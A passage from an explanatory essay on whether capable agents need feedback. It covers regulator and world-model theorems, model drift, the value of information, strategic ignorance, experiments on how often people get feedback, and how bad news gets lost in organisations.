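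Conant and Ashby made one point that favours the reply. They distinguished regulation that responds to errors from regulation that responds to their causes. When a cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain triggers heat production. But if someone blows ice-cold air past the cow, its blood temperature rises without falling first, because its skin has already sensed the cold. Conant and Ashby considered control by error inferior because the regulator can't act until some error has occurred. An agent that senses causes and knows their effects can therefore manage without reports of results. However, the cow still needs information from its skin, and it keeps the slower reflex as a backup. If its response to cold air were too weak, it could detect the mistake only through its blood temperature.

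Wentworth repaired the theorem by adding conditions under which a regulator must contain a model. The agent receives information in two rounds and has an incentive to store as little as possible between them. The second round determines which problem the agent has to solve. The possible problems must be varied enough that any difference in the agent's beliefs about the system would change its best decision in at least one of them. The smallest summary that still allows optimal decisions is then the agent's full probability distribution over the system's states.

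For example, a manager inspects a batch in the morning and writes a note to use in the afternoon, when a customer names a price and a penalty for leaks. If every customer offered the same terms, the note could be "ship" or "hold". If the terms can be anything, she has to write down the probability that the batch leaks. This note is a real model, but it contains only what she learned from the morning's inspection, so it will be wrong if someone drops the crate at noon.

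Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version of the theorem for agents with bodies, which sense only part of their surroundings. Whenever such an agent keeps things within acceptable limits, an observer can describe it as having beliefs that it updates consistently. For each internal state of the agent, the observer lists the outside conditions that can occur with that state while control lasts, and treats this list as the agent's belief. The model may be trivial, though. A doorstop succeeds without sensing anything, and its "belief" never changes. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that the original theorem and its counterpart in control engineering define a model so loosely that even systems without one qualify.

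A doorstop works without feedback unless somebody pushes the door too hard, so it is a counterexample to the claim that every agent needs feedback. But it works because its shape suits the door, not because it can predict anything, so it isn't evidence that a model can replace lost information.

### What capable agents must know

More recent theorems start from an agent's performance and derive what it must have learned. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) studied agents that keep making good decisions after any of a large set of changes to their environment. They proved that in almost all such environments, the agent's decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model. A causal model predicts what would happen if someone changed a variable, not just which variables tend to occur together. Conversely, an agent with an accurate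 causal model can work out the best decision after a change without trial and error.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment. If she knows how it affects their diseases and symptoms, she can judge who is at risk on her first day, without any reports of her own mistakes. This is the best case for replacing feedback with a model, but she has to know that the patients received the treatment. The agent in their theorem is also told what has changed. They chose this easier task deliberately, because any knowledge it requires is also necessary for adapting to unannounced changes. But a causal model doesn't reveal that a change has occurred, so a manager with a perfect model of valves can calculate the effect of cheaper rubber only if somebody tells her that the supplier has switched.

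Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents that pursue many goals in one environment. Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Suppose the agent can pursue any goal of up to n steps, with a chance of success at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its choices then reveal P with an error of at most

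√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by offering the agent bets. For instance, the agent might have to commit in advance to either "at most k of the next fifty batches will leak" or "more than k will leak". If one batch in ten leaks, a competent agent switches from one bet to the other near k = 5, and the switching point shows the leak rate implied by its choices. Fifty batches correspond to a goal of about 101 steps. If the agent does at least 90% as well as the best possible agent, the formula limits the error in the estimated leak rate to about 0.045.

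Richens and colleagues experimented with an artificial environment of 20 states and 5 actions, and recovered fairly accurate models of it even from agents that failed completely at some goals. But they also proved that an agent optimizing only for the next step need not have learned anything about the environment's transition probabilities.

Later papers weaken the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of their environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average. Nayebi also points out that no such theorem can guarantee that an agent represents distinctions its goals never test. For example, a manager whose customers have only piped cold water may perform perfectly without knowing anything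 about steam.

These results make it likely that a capable agent has a good model, but they do not show that the model stays good after feedback ends. Richens and colleagues, Cifuentes and Nayebi all assume a stationary environment, in which the transition probabilities never change. Richens and colleagues add that an agent that cannot learn an adequate model beforehand will need to learn some things as it goes along, and can learn them only as fast as it can interact with the environment.

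### How a true model goes out of date

Suppose the manager starts out knowing exactly the pressure at which her seals fail. Each week, small changes in the rubber and the machines shift the true figure by a random amount with mean zero and variance q, independent of earlier shifts. Her error grows like the drifting boat's, except that a rule is drifting instead of the system's state. After n weeks without a test, the error has a variance of nq and a typical size of √(nq). If she can tolerate an error variance of V, she can go V/q weeks without a test.

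| Typical weekly shift (bar) | q | Weeks until the typical error reaches 0.5 bar |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 2,500 (about 48 years) |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

Greater capability can't improve her starting estimate, which is already perfect in the example, but it can reduce q. If seals always weaken in winter, an agent that understands why can predict that part of the change. Only the remainder counts as drift, and greater capability can't remove it because it is unpredictable by definition. If the true figure tends to return to its usual value, the error variance levels off, and the agent may be able to tolerate it indefinitely. How long a capable agent can rely on its model therefore depends on how fast the world changes, and can range from a few weeks to decades.

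To measure drift in people, Jan Souman and colleagues asked volunteers to walk straight ahead for several hours in a large, flat forest, and tracked them by satellite (*Walking Straight into Circles*, 2009). The four who walked under an overcast sky all went in circles, and three repeatedly crossed their own paths without noticing. Two others, who could see the sun most of the time, kept an almost straight course. In a separate test, blindfolded walkers often went in circles less than 20 metres across. Most did not turn consistently to one side, which they would have done if one leg were longer than the other. Souman and colleagues concluded that small random errors build up in a walker's sense of which way is straight ahead.

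Only six people walked in the forest, but the difference between cloud and sun is striking. The walkers under cloud could see the trees and feel their own steps, which gave them plenty of information but almost none about their compass direction. The sun supplied much less information, but it was enough to correct the drift.

### A worse model needs more feedback

A drifting model also raises the amount of feedback an agent needs to keep control. With a known growth factor a, that minimum is log2 a bits per step. Okano and Ishii (2018), in *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties*, calculated it for an agent that knows only that the factor lies between a − ε and a + ε. For a single variable, the agent needs more than

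log2 [ 2 ln(1 − ε) / ln((a − ε)/(a + ε)) ]

bits per step, provided that a − ε is above 1. For a = 2, this gives the following values.

| Uncertainty ε | Feedback must exceed (bits per step) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.07 |
| 0.35 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 1.44 |
| 0.9 | 2.25 |

An agent that knew the factor was 2.35, the worst value in the range, would need only 1.23 bits. An agent therefore needs more bits when it knows only that the factor lies between 1.65 and 2.35.

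As ε approaches 1, the requirement grows without limit. To see why, suppose x lies in an interval of width 1 centred on the target, and the agent observes x = 0.5 exactly. Before any correction, the next value lies between 0.5(a − ε) and 0.5(a + ε), an interval of width ε. If ε is 1 or more, even a perfect observation leaves the agent at least as uncertain as before. These figures apply to an agent that does not use earlier observations to narrow down the growth factor. One that did might need less, but it would need feedback to do so.

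A better model can reduce the feedback an agent needs, but not below log2 a. So if the system is unstable, no model, however good, can replace feedback.

### Actions that also produce information

The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum pointed out in *Dual Control Theory* (1960) that an action both moves the system towards the agent's goal and produces evidence of how the system responds. The best action for one purpose is often not the best for the other.

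Suppose that a system follows the rule

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t)

and the agent believes that a = 2 and b = 1. It always applies the correction u = −2x, which brings x to zero. If in fact a = 3 and b = 1.5, the same correction also brings x to zero, because 3x − 3x = 0. The agent's predictions come true every time, so it has no reason to doubt its model. Then a fault limits the correction to u = −x. The agent expects x to stay where it is, but x grows by half at every step. This agent had perfect observations and had suppressed nothing. It could have found its error earlier by occasionally varying the correction on purpose, at a small cost in control.

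An agent that recognises its uncertainty can also fail to learn because it acts too cautiously. Suppose it knows that a = 1, and its estimate of b is 1 with a variance of P. The correction that minimises the expected squared error at the next step is −x/(1 + P). When P is 9, this correction is a tenth of what it would be with no uncertainty, and it produces a hundredth of the evidence about b, because the evidence depends on the square of the correction. If b is also drifting, P keeps rising, and the agent may end up making almost no correction and therefore learning almost nothing about b.

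Feldbaum proposed choosing each action both for its effect on the goal and for what it would reveal. The exact calculation is impractical for all but the simplest systems, because the agent has to consider everything it might learn later and how it would respond. Engineers often add small deliberate variations to the actions instead.

### The hot stove effect

Learning from experience can stop an agent from collecting evidence even when the agent isn't trying to avoid the truth. Jerker Denrell and James March described how this happens in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001) and called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and would never sit on one again, hot or cold.

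Suppose an agent can choose a safe option with a reward of 0, or a risky one with a reward of either 2 or −1, each equally likely. The risky option is better because its average reward is 0.5. The agent does not know this, so it tries the risky option and keeps choosing it as long as its average reward so far is at least 0.

Half the time, the first result is −1. The agent then switches to the safe option, which gives it no information about the risky one, so its estimate stays at −1. If the first result is 2, the agent continues, but a later run of losses can still push its average below 0. The probability p that its average ever falls below 0 satisfies p = ½ + ½p³, because after a win of 2 its total must fall by 1 three separate times. The solution is p ≈ 0.62, so about 62% of such agents permanently reject the better option, while the other 38% learn its true value.

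The opposite mistake, overrating a bad option because of early luck, corrects itself because the agent keeps choosing the option and sees its poor results. Denrell and March found that this asymmetry biases learners against risky and unfamiliar alternatives. Learning more slowly reduces the bias, but it also makes the agent stay longer with poor options.

The same thing can happen to a critic. If the engineer's first warning is a false alarm, the manager may stop reading his reports. She has real evidence for doubting him, but her error lasts because she no longer sees the accurate warnings that could restore his reputation.

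Even a perfectly rational learner can fall into this trap. In *Rational Learning and Information Sampling* (2011), Gaël Le Mens and Jerker Denrell proved that learners who process information perfectly and know how their sample came about can still make systematic errors if they care about the payoffs from what they sample, and not only about learning.

For example, suppose that a new option is equally likely to be good or bad, and that the agent has three rounds in which to use it. A good option pays 1 three times in four and −1 otherwise, while a bad one does the reverse. The safe option again pays 0. Trying the new option once is worthwhile. If the first result is a loss, the probability that the option is good falls to one in four, and another try would lose 0.25 on average. Even a win on that try would only bring the agent back to even odds with one round left, when the new option has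 an expected payoff of 0, so a rational agent stops after the first loss. After two rounds, there is a 1 in 8 chance that the agent has rejected a good option, but only a 1 in 32 chance that it has a bad option and still thinks it is probably good.

This agent has a blind spot, but stopping was still its best policy, because further testing would lose more on average than it would gain. The argument's sixth premise, that the loss exceeds what the agent gains by doing without the information, is therefore false for this agent. If the agent had a longer future, more tests would be worth running, so it would miss fewer good options.

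### Can an agent detect its own blindness?

An agent can know that it lacks feedback without knowing what the feedback would have shown. The Kalman filter accounts for a missing observation by increasing its estimate of its own error. Likewise, the manager can calculate that her figure for the seals has a typical error of 0.5 bar after 25 weeks, but only if she knows q, which measures how fast the seals change. She needs repeated tests to estimate q, so she may go too long without testing because her last estimate is out of date.

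An agent usually detects a change from its prediction errors, the differences between what it predicts and what it observes. If its model is right, these errors should have the size it expects and no pattern, so larger or patterned errors mean that something has changed. This works only if the change affects a signal the agent still receives. The agent with the wrong a and b had no prediction errors until the fault. Distorted reports are worse, because staff who write what the manager expects make her predictions look more accurate. She might take the falling error as proof that she no longer needs the tests.

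Random audits do not depend on what the agent already believes. If 5% of reports are false, checking 60 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false report. Audits also counteract the hot stove effect, because an agent that occasionally retries a rejected option keeps receiving evidence about it. If the option really loses 0.5 a round, retrying it in one round out of twenty loses only 0.025 a round on average.

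How often to audit depends on the drift and on how long the agent expects to stay. Suppose that each week without a test adds 10 to the manager's expected weekly loss, and that a test costs 500 and removes the error. Testing every ten weeks is cheapest, at an average of 95 a week, compared with 120 for testing every five or every twenty weeks. If the drift added only 0.1 a week, she should test about every hundred weeks. A manager who has an accurate figure today and leaves in ten weeks should not test, because going without costs her 450 in total, less than a single test, though her successor inherits the error.

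An audit can also miss the problem. If one report in a thousand is false, checking 60 has about a 6% chance of finding a false one, even if that one error would ruin the factory. Staff who know which batch the auditor will check can prepare it. An auditor who relies on the same people for information may repeat their mistakes, and testing for leaks at low pressure won't reveal a valve that fails in steam.

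A reserved channel is one that the agent keeps open whatever it currently believes, such as an inspector whose reports nobody else can alter. The occasional range check in the scheme of Kostina and colleagues serves the same purpose. Such a channel fails if the inspector fears punishment or the agent never reads his reports. It is also easy to close, because an inspector who finds a serious fault once in a hundred months looks unnecessary the rest of the time. A manager who judges him by recent experience will probably dismiss him before he finds anything.

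## Can an agent be better off knowing less?

A manager who dismisses an inspector saves the inspector's wages. But if information takes no money or effort to produce or read, and nobody else sees it, an agent never lowers its expected payoff by looking at it before acting. I. J. Good, a British statistician, proved this in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). His proof depends on conditions that many real agents don't meet, and those agents can sometimes gain from ignorance.

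### Good's theorem

A manager must decide whether to continue a project that is sound with probability 0.8. Continuing pays 10 if the project is sound and loses 30 if it is flawed. Stopping pays 0. Without a report, she continues, and her expected payoff is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. With a perfect report, she continues only if the project is sound, and her expected payoff is 0.8 × 10 = 8.

Now suppose the report catches half the flaws and raises no false alarms. One time in ten she gets a warning and stops. Otherwise she continues. Her overall expected payoff is 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 5. The table splits these figures by what the report contains, with each payoff multiplied by its probability.

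| Action | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | −3 | 5 | 2 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better action in each column | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Without the report, the manager must choose one row for both columns, and the better row total is 2. With the report, she can choose a row for each column, including the same row for both, so she cannot expect less than 2.

Good's proof extends this to any number of actions and signals. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets it out as follows. Let u(i,j) be the payoff of action j if hypothesis H(i) is true, and let E(k) be the possible signals. Define

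f(j,k) = sum over i of P(H(i)) × P(E(k) given H(i)) × u(i,j)

This is the entry in row j and column k of the table. After seeing E(k), the agent picks the action with the largest f(j,k), because dividing a column by the probability of its signal does not change which entry is largest. Its expected payoff is therefore the sum of the column maxima. An agent that does not look gets the largest row total. In every column, the maximum is at least as large as the entry for the action that the uninformed agent would have chosen. Adding up the columns gives

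sum over k of max over j of f(j,k) ≥ max over j of sum over k of f(j,k)

The two sides are equal only if a single action is best after every signal. Otherwise the agent gains by looking.

Several people found versions of this result before Good. Torsell lists an unpublished note by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, a 1954 proof by the statistician L. J. Savage, and a neglected 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Hosiasson showed that if bettors' probabilities match how often the events happen, then over a long series of bets a better-informed bettor actually wins, and doesn't just expect to win, at least as much as a less-informed one.

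True information can still do harm in a single case. A report that sometimes raises false alarms will occasionally stop a sound project, and the manager will lose the 10 she would have earned without the report. Good's theorem is about the average over everything the report might have contained.

### Reports that are worth nothing

With these payoffs, the manager should continue as long as the probability that the project is sound exceeds 0.75. Suppose a nervous engineer warns about half of the flawed projects and 40% of the sound ones. After a warning, the probability that the project is sound is 0.32/0.42, or about 0.76. The warning should make her less confident, but she continues whether or not he warns her. His report therefore has zero value to her, and she could silence him without lowering her expected payoff.

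Even a perfect report would not help her if a contract required her to finish the project and she could do nothing to prepare for a flaw. In both cases the argument's fifth premise is false, and the blind spot does not make her worse off.

The value of a report also depends on what else the agent can do. *Making Information More Valuable* (Whitmeyer, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who can leave an injured hand alone or put it in a cast. If her patient's insurer starts to cover exercises, a tolerable treatment when she is unsure, information that barely shifts her beliefs can become worthless, because she prescribes exercises either way. Adding surgery, by contrast, never makes information less valuable, because surgery is right only when she is confident that a bone is broken and displaced.

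The manager's equivalent of exercises might be a small pilot that pays 5 if the project is sound and loses 1 if it is flawed. Without a report, she would choose the pilot and expect 3.8. With the report that catches half the flaws, she still expects 5, since she stops if it warns her and continues in full if it doesn't. The report now adds 1.2 instead of 3. A capable agent usually has more options than a weak one, and depending on what those options are, it may lose more or less by not knowing.

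### Comparing one source with another

An agent that suppresses one source often relies on another, so it needs some way to compare them. In the early 1950s, the American statistician David Blackwell defined an ordering in which source 1 ranks above source 2 if every agent would prefer it, whatever the agent believed beforehand and whatever decision it faces. He proved that this is true exactly when the signals of source 2 can be produced by adding noise to those of source 1, without further information about the world. For example, a perfect report ranks above one that catches half the flaws, because a clerk could produce the second by tearing up a random half of the warnings in the first.

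Most pairs of sources have no such ranking. Suppose a second engineer catches every flaw but also warns about a quarter of the sound projects. If a flawed project loses 30, the manager's expected payoff is 6 with his report and 5 with the report of the first engineer, who catches half the flaws, so she should prefer the second engineer. If a flawed project loses only 12, her expected payoff is still 6 with the second engineer's report but 6.8 with the first's, so she should prefer the first.

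Suppression can degrade a source of information or replace it with a different one. Staff who blur or drop warnings without adding information of their own can only move a report down Blackwell's ordering, so an agent that meets Good's conditions never gains from the change. A ruler who replaces critics with informers may get a source that ranks neither above nor below the old one, and whether that harms him depends on the decisions he has to make.

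### When looking is not free

Good's theorem requires more than free information. Looking must not change what the actions achieve. A manager who tests a valve until it bursts, for example, learns how strong it was but can no longer sell it. The agent must also start with exact probabilities and update them correctly. Nobody else may behave differently because the agent has looked, and the agent that acts later must have the same goals as the one that decides whether to look. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false".

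The commonest cost is attention. Economists call the study of it *rational inattention*, a theory that Christopher Sims developed in the early 2000s. A rationally inattentive agent ignores some of what it could know because using it would take more effort than it is worth. Fox and Tishby (2015), in *Optimal Selective Attention in Reactive Agents*, apply a similar idea to artificial agents, for which they call information both valuable and a "curse". An agent that keeps every distinction it observes needs an unmanageable number of internal states. Their agent minimises

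total cost = cost of its mistakes + (1/β) × bits of information used

The bits measure how much its actions depend on its observations, and 1/β is the price of each bit.

If the manager responds to every flaw, her actions carry 0.72 bits about the state of the project and her expected payoff rises by 6, before subtracting anything for processing information. If she responds to only half the flaws, chosen at random, her actions carry 0.27 bits and her payoff rises by 3. Responding to every flaw is best if processing each bit reduces her payoff by less than about 6.6, responding to half is best between 6.6 and about 11.2, and ignoring the reports is best above that. The last case is an exception to the claim that ignoring information harms the agent. It should become rarer as agents become more capable, if greater capability makes each bit easier to process, but a more capable agent may also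 face many more reports.

Errors in using information can matter more than the effort of using it. The theorem can still hold when evidence is vague or uncertain. In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, Graves extended it to agents that learn nothing for certain but update consistently. It can fail when an agent counts the same evidence twice. In *Don't Believe Everything You Hear*, Salge and Polani (2014) simulated ten agents searching ten places for a treasure. An agent searching alone found it in about 18% of its turns. One agent that could also watch where the other nine went found it in about 30%. When every agent watched the others and the treasure never moved, the figure rose to 99%.

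Salge and Polani then let the treasure move occasionally and gave each agent a model that allowed for this. A lone agent again scored 18%, but a population of agents watching each other fell to 10%, no better than chance. They all followed one another to the same place because each treated the others' choices as independent evidence, when most were copies. The agents did better when they randomly discarded some of their observations. An agent that could tell copies from fresh evidence would not need to do this, so the simulation supports ignoring information only for agents that know they will misuse it.

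### When other people react

In 1971 the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that public information can leave everyone worse off by destroying insurance. Suppose that two farmers live in different valleys and know that one valley will flood, with equal chances for each. The surviving crop will be worth 100. If they agree to share it, each is certain of 50. But if a forecast reveals which valley will flood before they agree, the farmer in the safe valley will refuse. Before the forecast is released, each farmer therefore faces an even chance of 100 or nothing. If they dislike risk and can't use the forecast to save any crops, both would prefer the certain 50.

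Either farmer would still gain from seeing the forecast alone and in secret, since he could sign the agreement only when his own valley was going to flood. The loss comes from what the other farmer learns. Hirshleifer's case supports withholding a forecast from everybody until the agreement is signed, but it does not show that a farmer with private access to the forecast should avoid looking at it.

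The economist Thomas Schelling described cases in which an agent gains from its own ignorance. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he pointed out that a threat cannot deter somebody who cannot receive it. A shopkeeper who reads a blackmailer's letter may find that paying is his best option. A blackmailer who knows that the shopkeeper never sees his post has no reason to write. The shopkeeper's ignorance works as a commitment, which limits an agent's later choices in order to change what others do now.

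Ignorance protects the shopkeeper only if the blackmailer knows about it. A shopkeeper who merely forgets to open his letters gets no protection, and one who could read them while convincing everyone that he did not would be at least as safe and better informed, because the protection comes from the blackmailer's belief. Agents resort to real ignorance, and lose the information, when a pretence would not be convincing.

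Jacques Crémer applied the same reasoning to employment in *Arm's Length Relationships* (1995). An employer who can easily find out why a job went badly may discover that the worker is able but was unlucky, in which case it is in her interest to keep him. A worker who expects this has less reason to work hard, because a bad result no longer threatens his job. An employer who cannot investigate will dismiss people after bad results, sometimes unfairly, and the threat makes everyone work harder. She makes worse decisions about whom to keep, but she may gain more from the extra effort than she loses from those decisions.

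Crémer's employer gains from knowing less only if she still sees the results, because otherwise she would have nothing to punish. If her threat leads subordinates to slant their reports of those results, she loses the information the arrangement depends on. Greater capability may remove the benefit of inattention, but it does not remove the benefit of strategic ignorance. An agent that can understand any report instantly might still prefer that its opponents know it has not read one, so the argument's sixth premise can be false no matter how capable the agent is.

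### When the agent cannot rely on its later choices

An agent's future self can cause the same trouble as an opponent. *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti, 2000) studies people who give too much weight to the present, know they do, and cannot commit themselves to future choices.

Suppose a cigarette tomorrow would give a woman a pleasure of 5, followed years later by a harm of either 8 or 16, with equal probability. Today she weighs pleasure and harm equally, so she wants her later self to refuse in either case. Tomorrow she will count the later harm at half its value. If she knows only that the harm averages 12, she will count it as 6 and refuse. If a free test shows that the harm is 8, she will count it as 4 and smoke. By today's weighting, she then loses 3. This happens half the time, so the test lowers her expected payoff by 1.5. She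 is better off not taking it, even though she may then overestimate the harm.

Imprecise beliefs create a similar conflict between plans and later choices. An agent has imprecise beliefs if it considers a range of probabilities reasonable and cannot settle on one. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld showed in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008) that such an agent may pay to avoid free information. *Can free evidence be bad?* reaches the same conclusion for the main decision rules that philosophers have proposed for these agents.

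Suppose a manager can bet on a fair coin, winning 12 on heads and losing 10 on tails, so her expected payoff is 1. She does not know how likely a rival firm is to fail, and treats every probability from 0 to 1 as possible. Before she bets, somebody offers to tell her whether the two events match, meaning either heads and failure or tails and survival. If they match, the probability of heads becomes the probability that the rival fails. If they do not, it becomes the probability that the rival survives. Since both could be anything from 0 to 1, a manager who judges bets by their worst expected payoff will refuse after either answer and get 0 instead of 1.

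She could avoid the loss by deciding in advance to bet regardless of what she heard, and then sticking to that decision. The result therefore depends on how one thinks an agent makes a sequence of decisions, which *Can free evidence be bad?* acknowledges is likely to be controversial. Committing in advance would also help the smoker. Good's informed agent never does worse because it can always act as it would have acted in ignorance, whereas these two agents know they will not do so even though they could.

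### Experiments with less frequent feedback

Most experiments on the benefits of less feedback are about investment and test *myopic loss aversion*, the combination of disliking losses more than one likes equal gains and judging an investment over short periods. Stocks fall on a larger share of days than of years, so an investor who checks daily sees losses more often than one who checks yearly.

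Gneezy and Potters (1997), in *An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods*, gave participants money in each of nine rounds and let them bet any part of it. A bet won two and a half times the stake with probability one third, and otherwise lost the stake. One group bet and saw the result every round. The other group fixed its bets for three rounds at a time and saw the three results together. The second group bet more.

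Loss aversion predicts this. A stake of 1 gains an average of 0.17 a round. For somebody who weighs losses one and a half times as heavily as gains, a single round is worth 2.5/3 − 1.5 × 2/3 = −0.17, so she refuses. Over three rounds with the same stake, one win is enough to cover two losses, and the chance of losing overall drops from 67% to 30%. The three rounds together are worth about +0.06 to her, so she accepts, even though her tastes and the odds of each round are the same.

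Thaler, Tversky and colleagues (1997), in *The Effect of Myopia and Loss Aversion on Risk Taking*, found a similar result in a longer task where people had to learn the returns from experience. The investors who received the most frequent feedback took the least risk and earned the least money. When the experimenters raised all the payoffs enough to remove losses, people took more risk, which suggests that seeing losses had made them cautious. Unlike people subject to the hot stove effect, who stop collecting evidence after a bad result, these investors avoided risk even though they kept seeing the returns.

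The study closest to ordinary working life is Larson, List and Metcalfe's *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?* (2016). They invited professional currency traders to try a new trading platform without telling them it was an experiment. Each trader started with a balance of £1 million on the platform, could buy and sell a fund linked to the dollar for ten trading days, and kept 0.2% of any profit as credit. One group saw the price every second and the other every four hours. Both could trade at any time, so only the feedback differed, whereas Gneezy and Potters had also changed how often people could decide.

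| Larson and colleagues' traders | Price every second | Price every four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Share of portfolio in the fund, last fifth of the experiment | 27.4% | 36.4% |
| Average profit | 401,634 | 615,715 |
| Profit of the trader at the 90th percentile | under 262,000 | over 472,000 |

The traders with less feedback held a third more of the risky fund and made 53% more profit. Years of experience did not significantly change the effect.

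The 53% profit figure needs careful interpretation. Larson and colleagues built the fund to rise by making each upward movement slightly larger than the market movement it was based on, and one week's return was so extreme that it raised the average over all periods to 236%. Anyone who held more of the fund could therefore expect to earn more. In a fund built to fall, holding more would have lost the traders money. The average profit in each group is also well above the 90th percentile, so a few traders with very large profits account for much of it. The main comparison includes only 151 of the 342 traders who registered, because Larson and colleagues left out people who were not professionals, never logged in or never traded. The difference in holdings is better evidence than the difference in profit, though it too appeared only towards the end.

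Researchers disagree about whether the effect extends to realistic investments. The bet in Gneezy and Potters's design loses everything two times in three, which no ordinary fund does. *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking* (Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger, 2024) reports that a 2017 study by Beshears and colleagues, which paid participants more than $200,000 in total, found no such effect with more realistic returns. Schwaiger and colleagues then tested 2,245 students, changing one feature of the original design at a time. In one version the returns were +25% and −10%. They found the effect in every version, although it was smaller in some of the realistic ones, and suggested that earlier studies had too few participants to detect it. The effect is probably real but perhaps modest for most savers.

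*Evaluation Periods and Asset Prices in a Market Experiment* (Gneezy, Kapteyn and Potters, 2003) found that risky assets sold for significantly more when traders got less frequent feedback and had fewer chances to change their holdings. Higher prices benefit people who already own the asset, but later buyers pay more for the same returns. Larson and colleagues mention an Israeli fund manager, Bank Hapoalim, that switched from monthly to quarterly reports so that occasional falls would not scare investors. Its customers may have earned more as a result. But here one agent was withholding information from others, and a fund manager also has an interest in customers not noticing bad months.

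Nicholas Lurie and Jayashankar Swaminathan found that frequent feedback can worsen decisions even without fear of losses. In the four experiments in *Is Timely Information Always Better?* (2009), people decided how much stock to order while demand varied at random. When feedback came more often, they made worse decisions because they concentrated on the most recent figures and compared too few periods.

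A shopkeeper who bases each order on the latest sales figure can do better with less detailed figures. Suppose daily demand averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and each day is independent of the last. If she always orders 100, her typical error is 20. If she orders whatever she sold yesterday, her error rises to about 28, because it combines two days of noise. If she sees only ten-day averages and orders the latest one, her error is about 21. She gains from the coarser figures only because she copies the latest figure. With daily figures she could calculate the ten-day average herself, and would also notice sooner if demand really changed.

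### Feedback that lowers performance

The largest body of evidence concerns telling people how well they have done. In a 1996 meta-analysis, Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi combined 607 effects, with 23,663 observations. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, which would move a middling performer to about the 66th percentile. But more than a third of the effects were negative.

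Some of those negative results must be due to chance. The studies averaged about 39 observations per effect. If the true effect were always 0.41 and each study had two equal groups, about one result in ten would be negative by chance. The actual share was more than three times that, so some kinds of feedback very probably do make people perform worse. Kluger and DeNisi proposed that feedback helps less when it draws attention away from the task and towards the self, as praise and threats to self-esteem can.

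Benedikt Wisniewski, Klaus Zierer and John Hattie re-examined the question for students in *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (2020). Across 435 studies, they found an average effect of 0.48, but the effect varied widely by kind of feedback. Rewards and punishments averaged 0.24, while feedback that explained the task, how to go about it and sometimes how to monitor one's own work averaged 0.99. On these figures, the effect of feedback depends heavily on its content, so the overall average is a poor guide to what any one agent would lose by giving it up.

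Both meta-analyses use "feedback" more narrowly than control theorists do, to mean what somebody tells a person about her performance. People in the comparison groups could often still see some of how their own work was going. A negative effect therefore means that an added comment did harm, not that people work better without any sight of their results, so these studies don't support a manager's decision to cancel her pressure tests.

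### Filtering is not the same as destroying a channel

A defender of the original claim can reply that few of these agents suppressed information in the damaging sense. The traders who saw a price every four hours knew how the fund had done over that period. A shopkeeper who looks only at ten-day averages can return to daily figures if a competitor opens next door. Both cases are filtering, which removes detail but leaves the source intact.

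A variation on the project example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the report that catches half the flaws is worth 3 to the manager, but reading it takes time worth 4, so she is right to leave it unread. Having the engineer write it costs her 0.5 per project, which she could save by dismissing him. Then a new tool reduces the value of the time spent reading to 1, so each report would bring a net gain of 2. If the engineer is still there, she starts reading the next day. If she dismissed him and a replacement needs 20 projects to learn the work, she forgoes 40, which is as much as she would save in 80 projects without him. She should therefore keep having the reports written, even unread, if the chance of coming to need them is more than one in 80 per project.

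The reply is much weaker for commitment, because an agent that can quietly reopen the channel has not committed itself. If the blackmailer suspects that the shopkeeper reads his post at night, he will write anyway. The shopkeeper may have to give up all his post, including letters he would have wanted. The agent benefits because it has destroyed the channel, and it accepts the risk of needing the channel later.

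Even so, the agents in these models choose what not to know. Crémer's employer sees the results but gives up learning the reasons for bad ones, and the smoker declines a test for one risk. Both know which question they are leaving unanswered and can estimate how useful the answer might have been. A manager who frightens her staff out of mentioning problems cannot make that estimate, because she doesn't know which problems they would have mentioned.

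## How does bad news get lost inside organisations, and what does that cost?

An organisation can lose bad news even when nobody in charge wants to suppress it. The person who first notices a problem may have reasons to keep quiet, and each level of management adds another person who decides whether to pass the warning on.

### Why people keep bad news to themselves

Psychologists call the reluctance to pass on bad news the MUM effect, after a 1970 paper by Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser on "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser wanted to show that people hold news back simply because it is bad, so they designed an experiment without obvious rewards or punishments for the messenger. A student learned that another participant should phone home about either good or bad news, which the student had not caused and had no stake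 in. Students were more likely to tell the other participant what kind of news it was when it was good.

*It's More Than Self-Presentation*, a later experiment with 309 people, also found that people were most reluctant to share news when it was bad. They were no less reluctant when the recipient contacted them by text message or email than when they met face to face. Participants seemed to fear upsetting the recipient more than looking bad themselves. Kind managers may therefore miss bad news, as frightening managers may, although these experiments don't show how often people withhold serious warnings at work.

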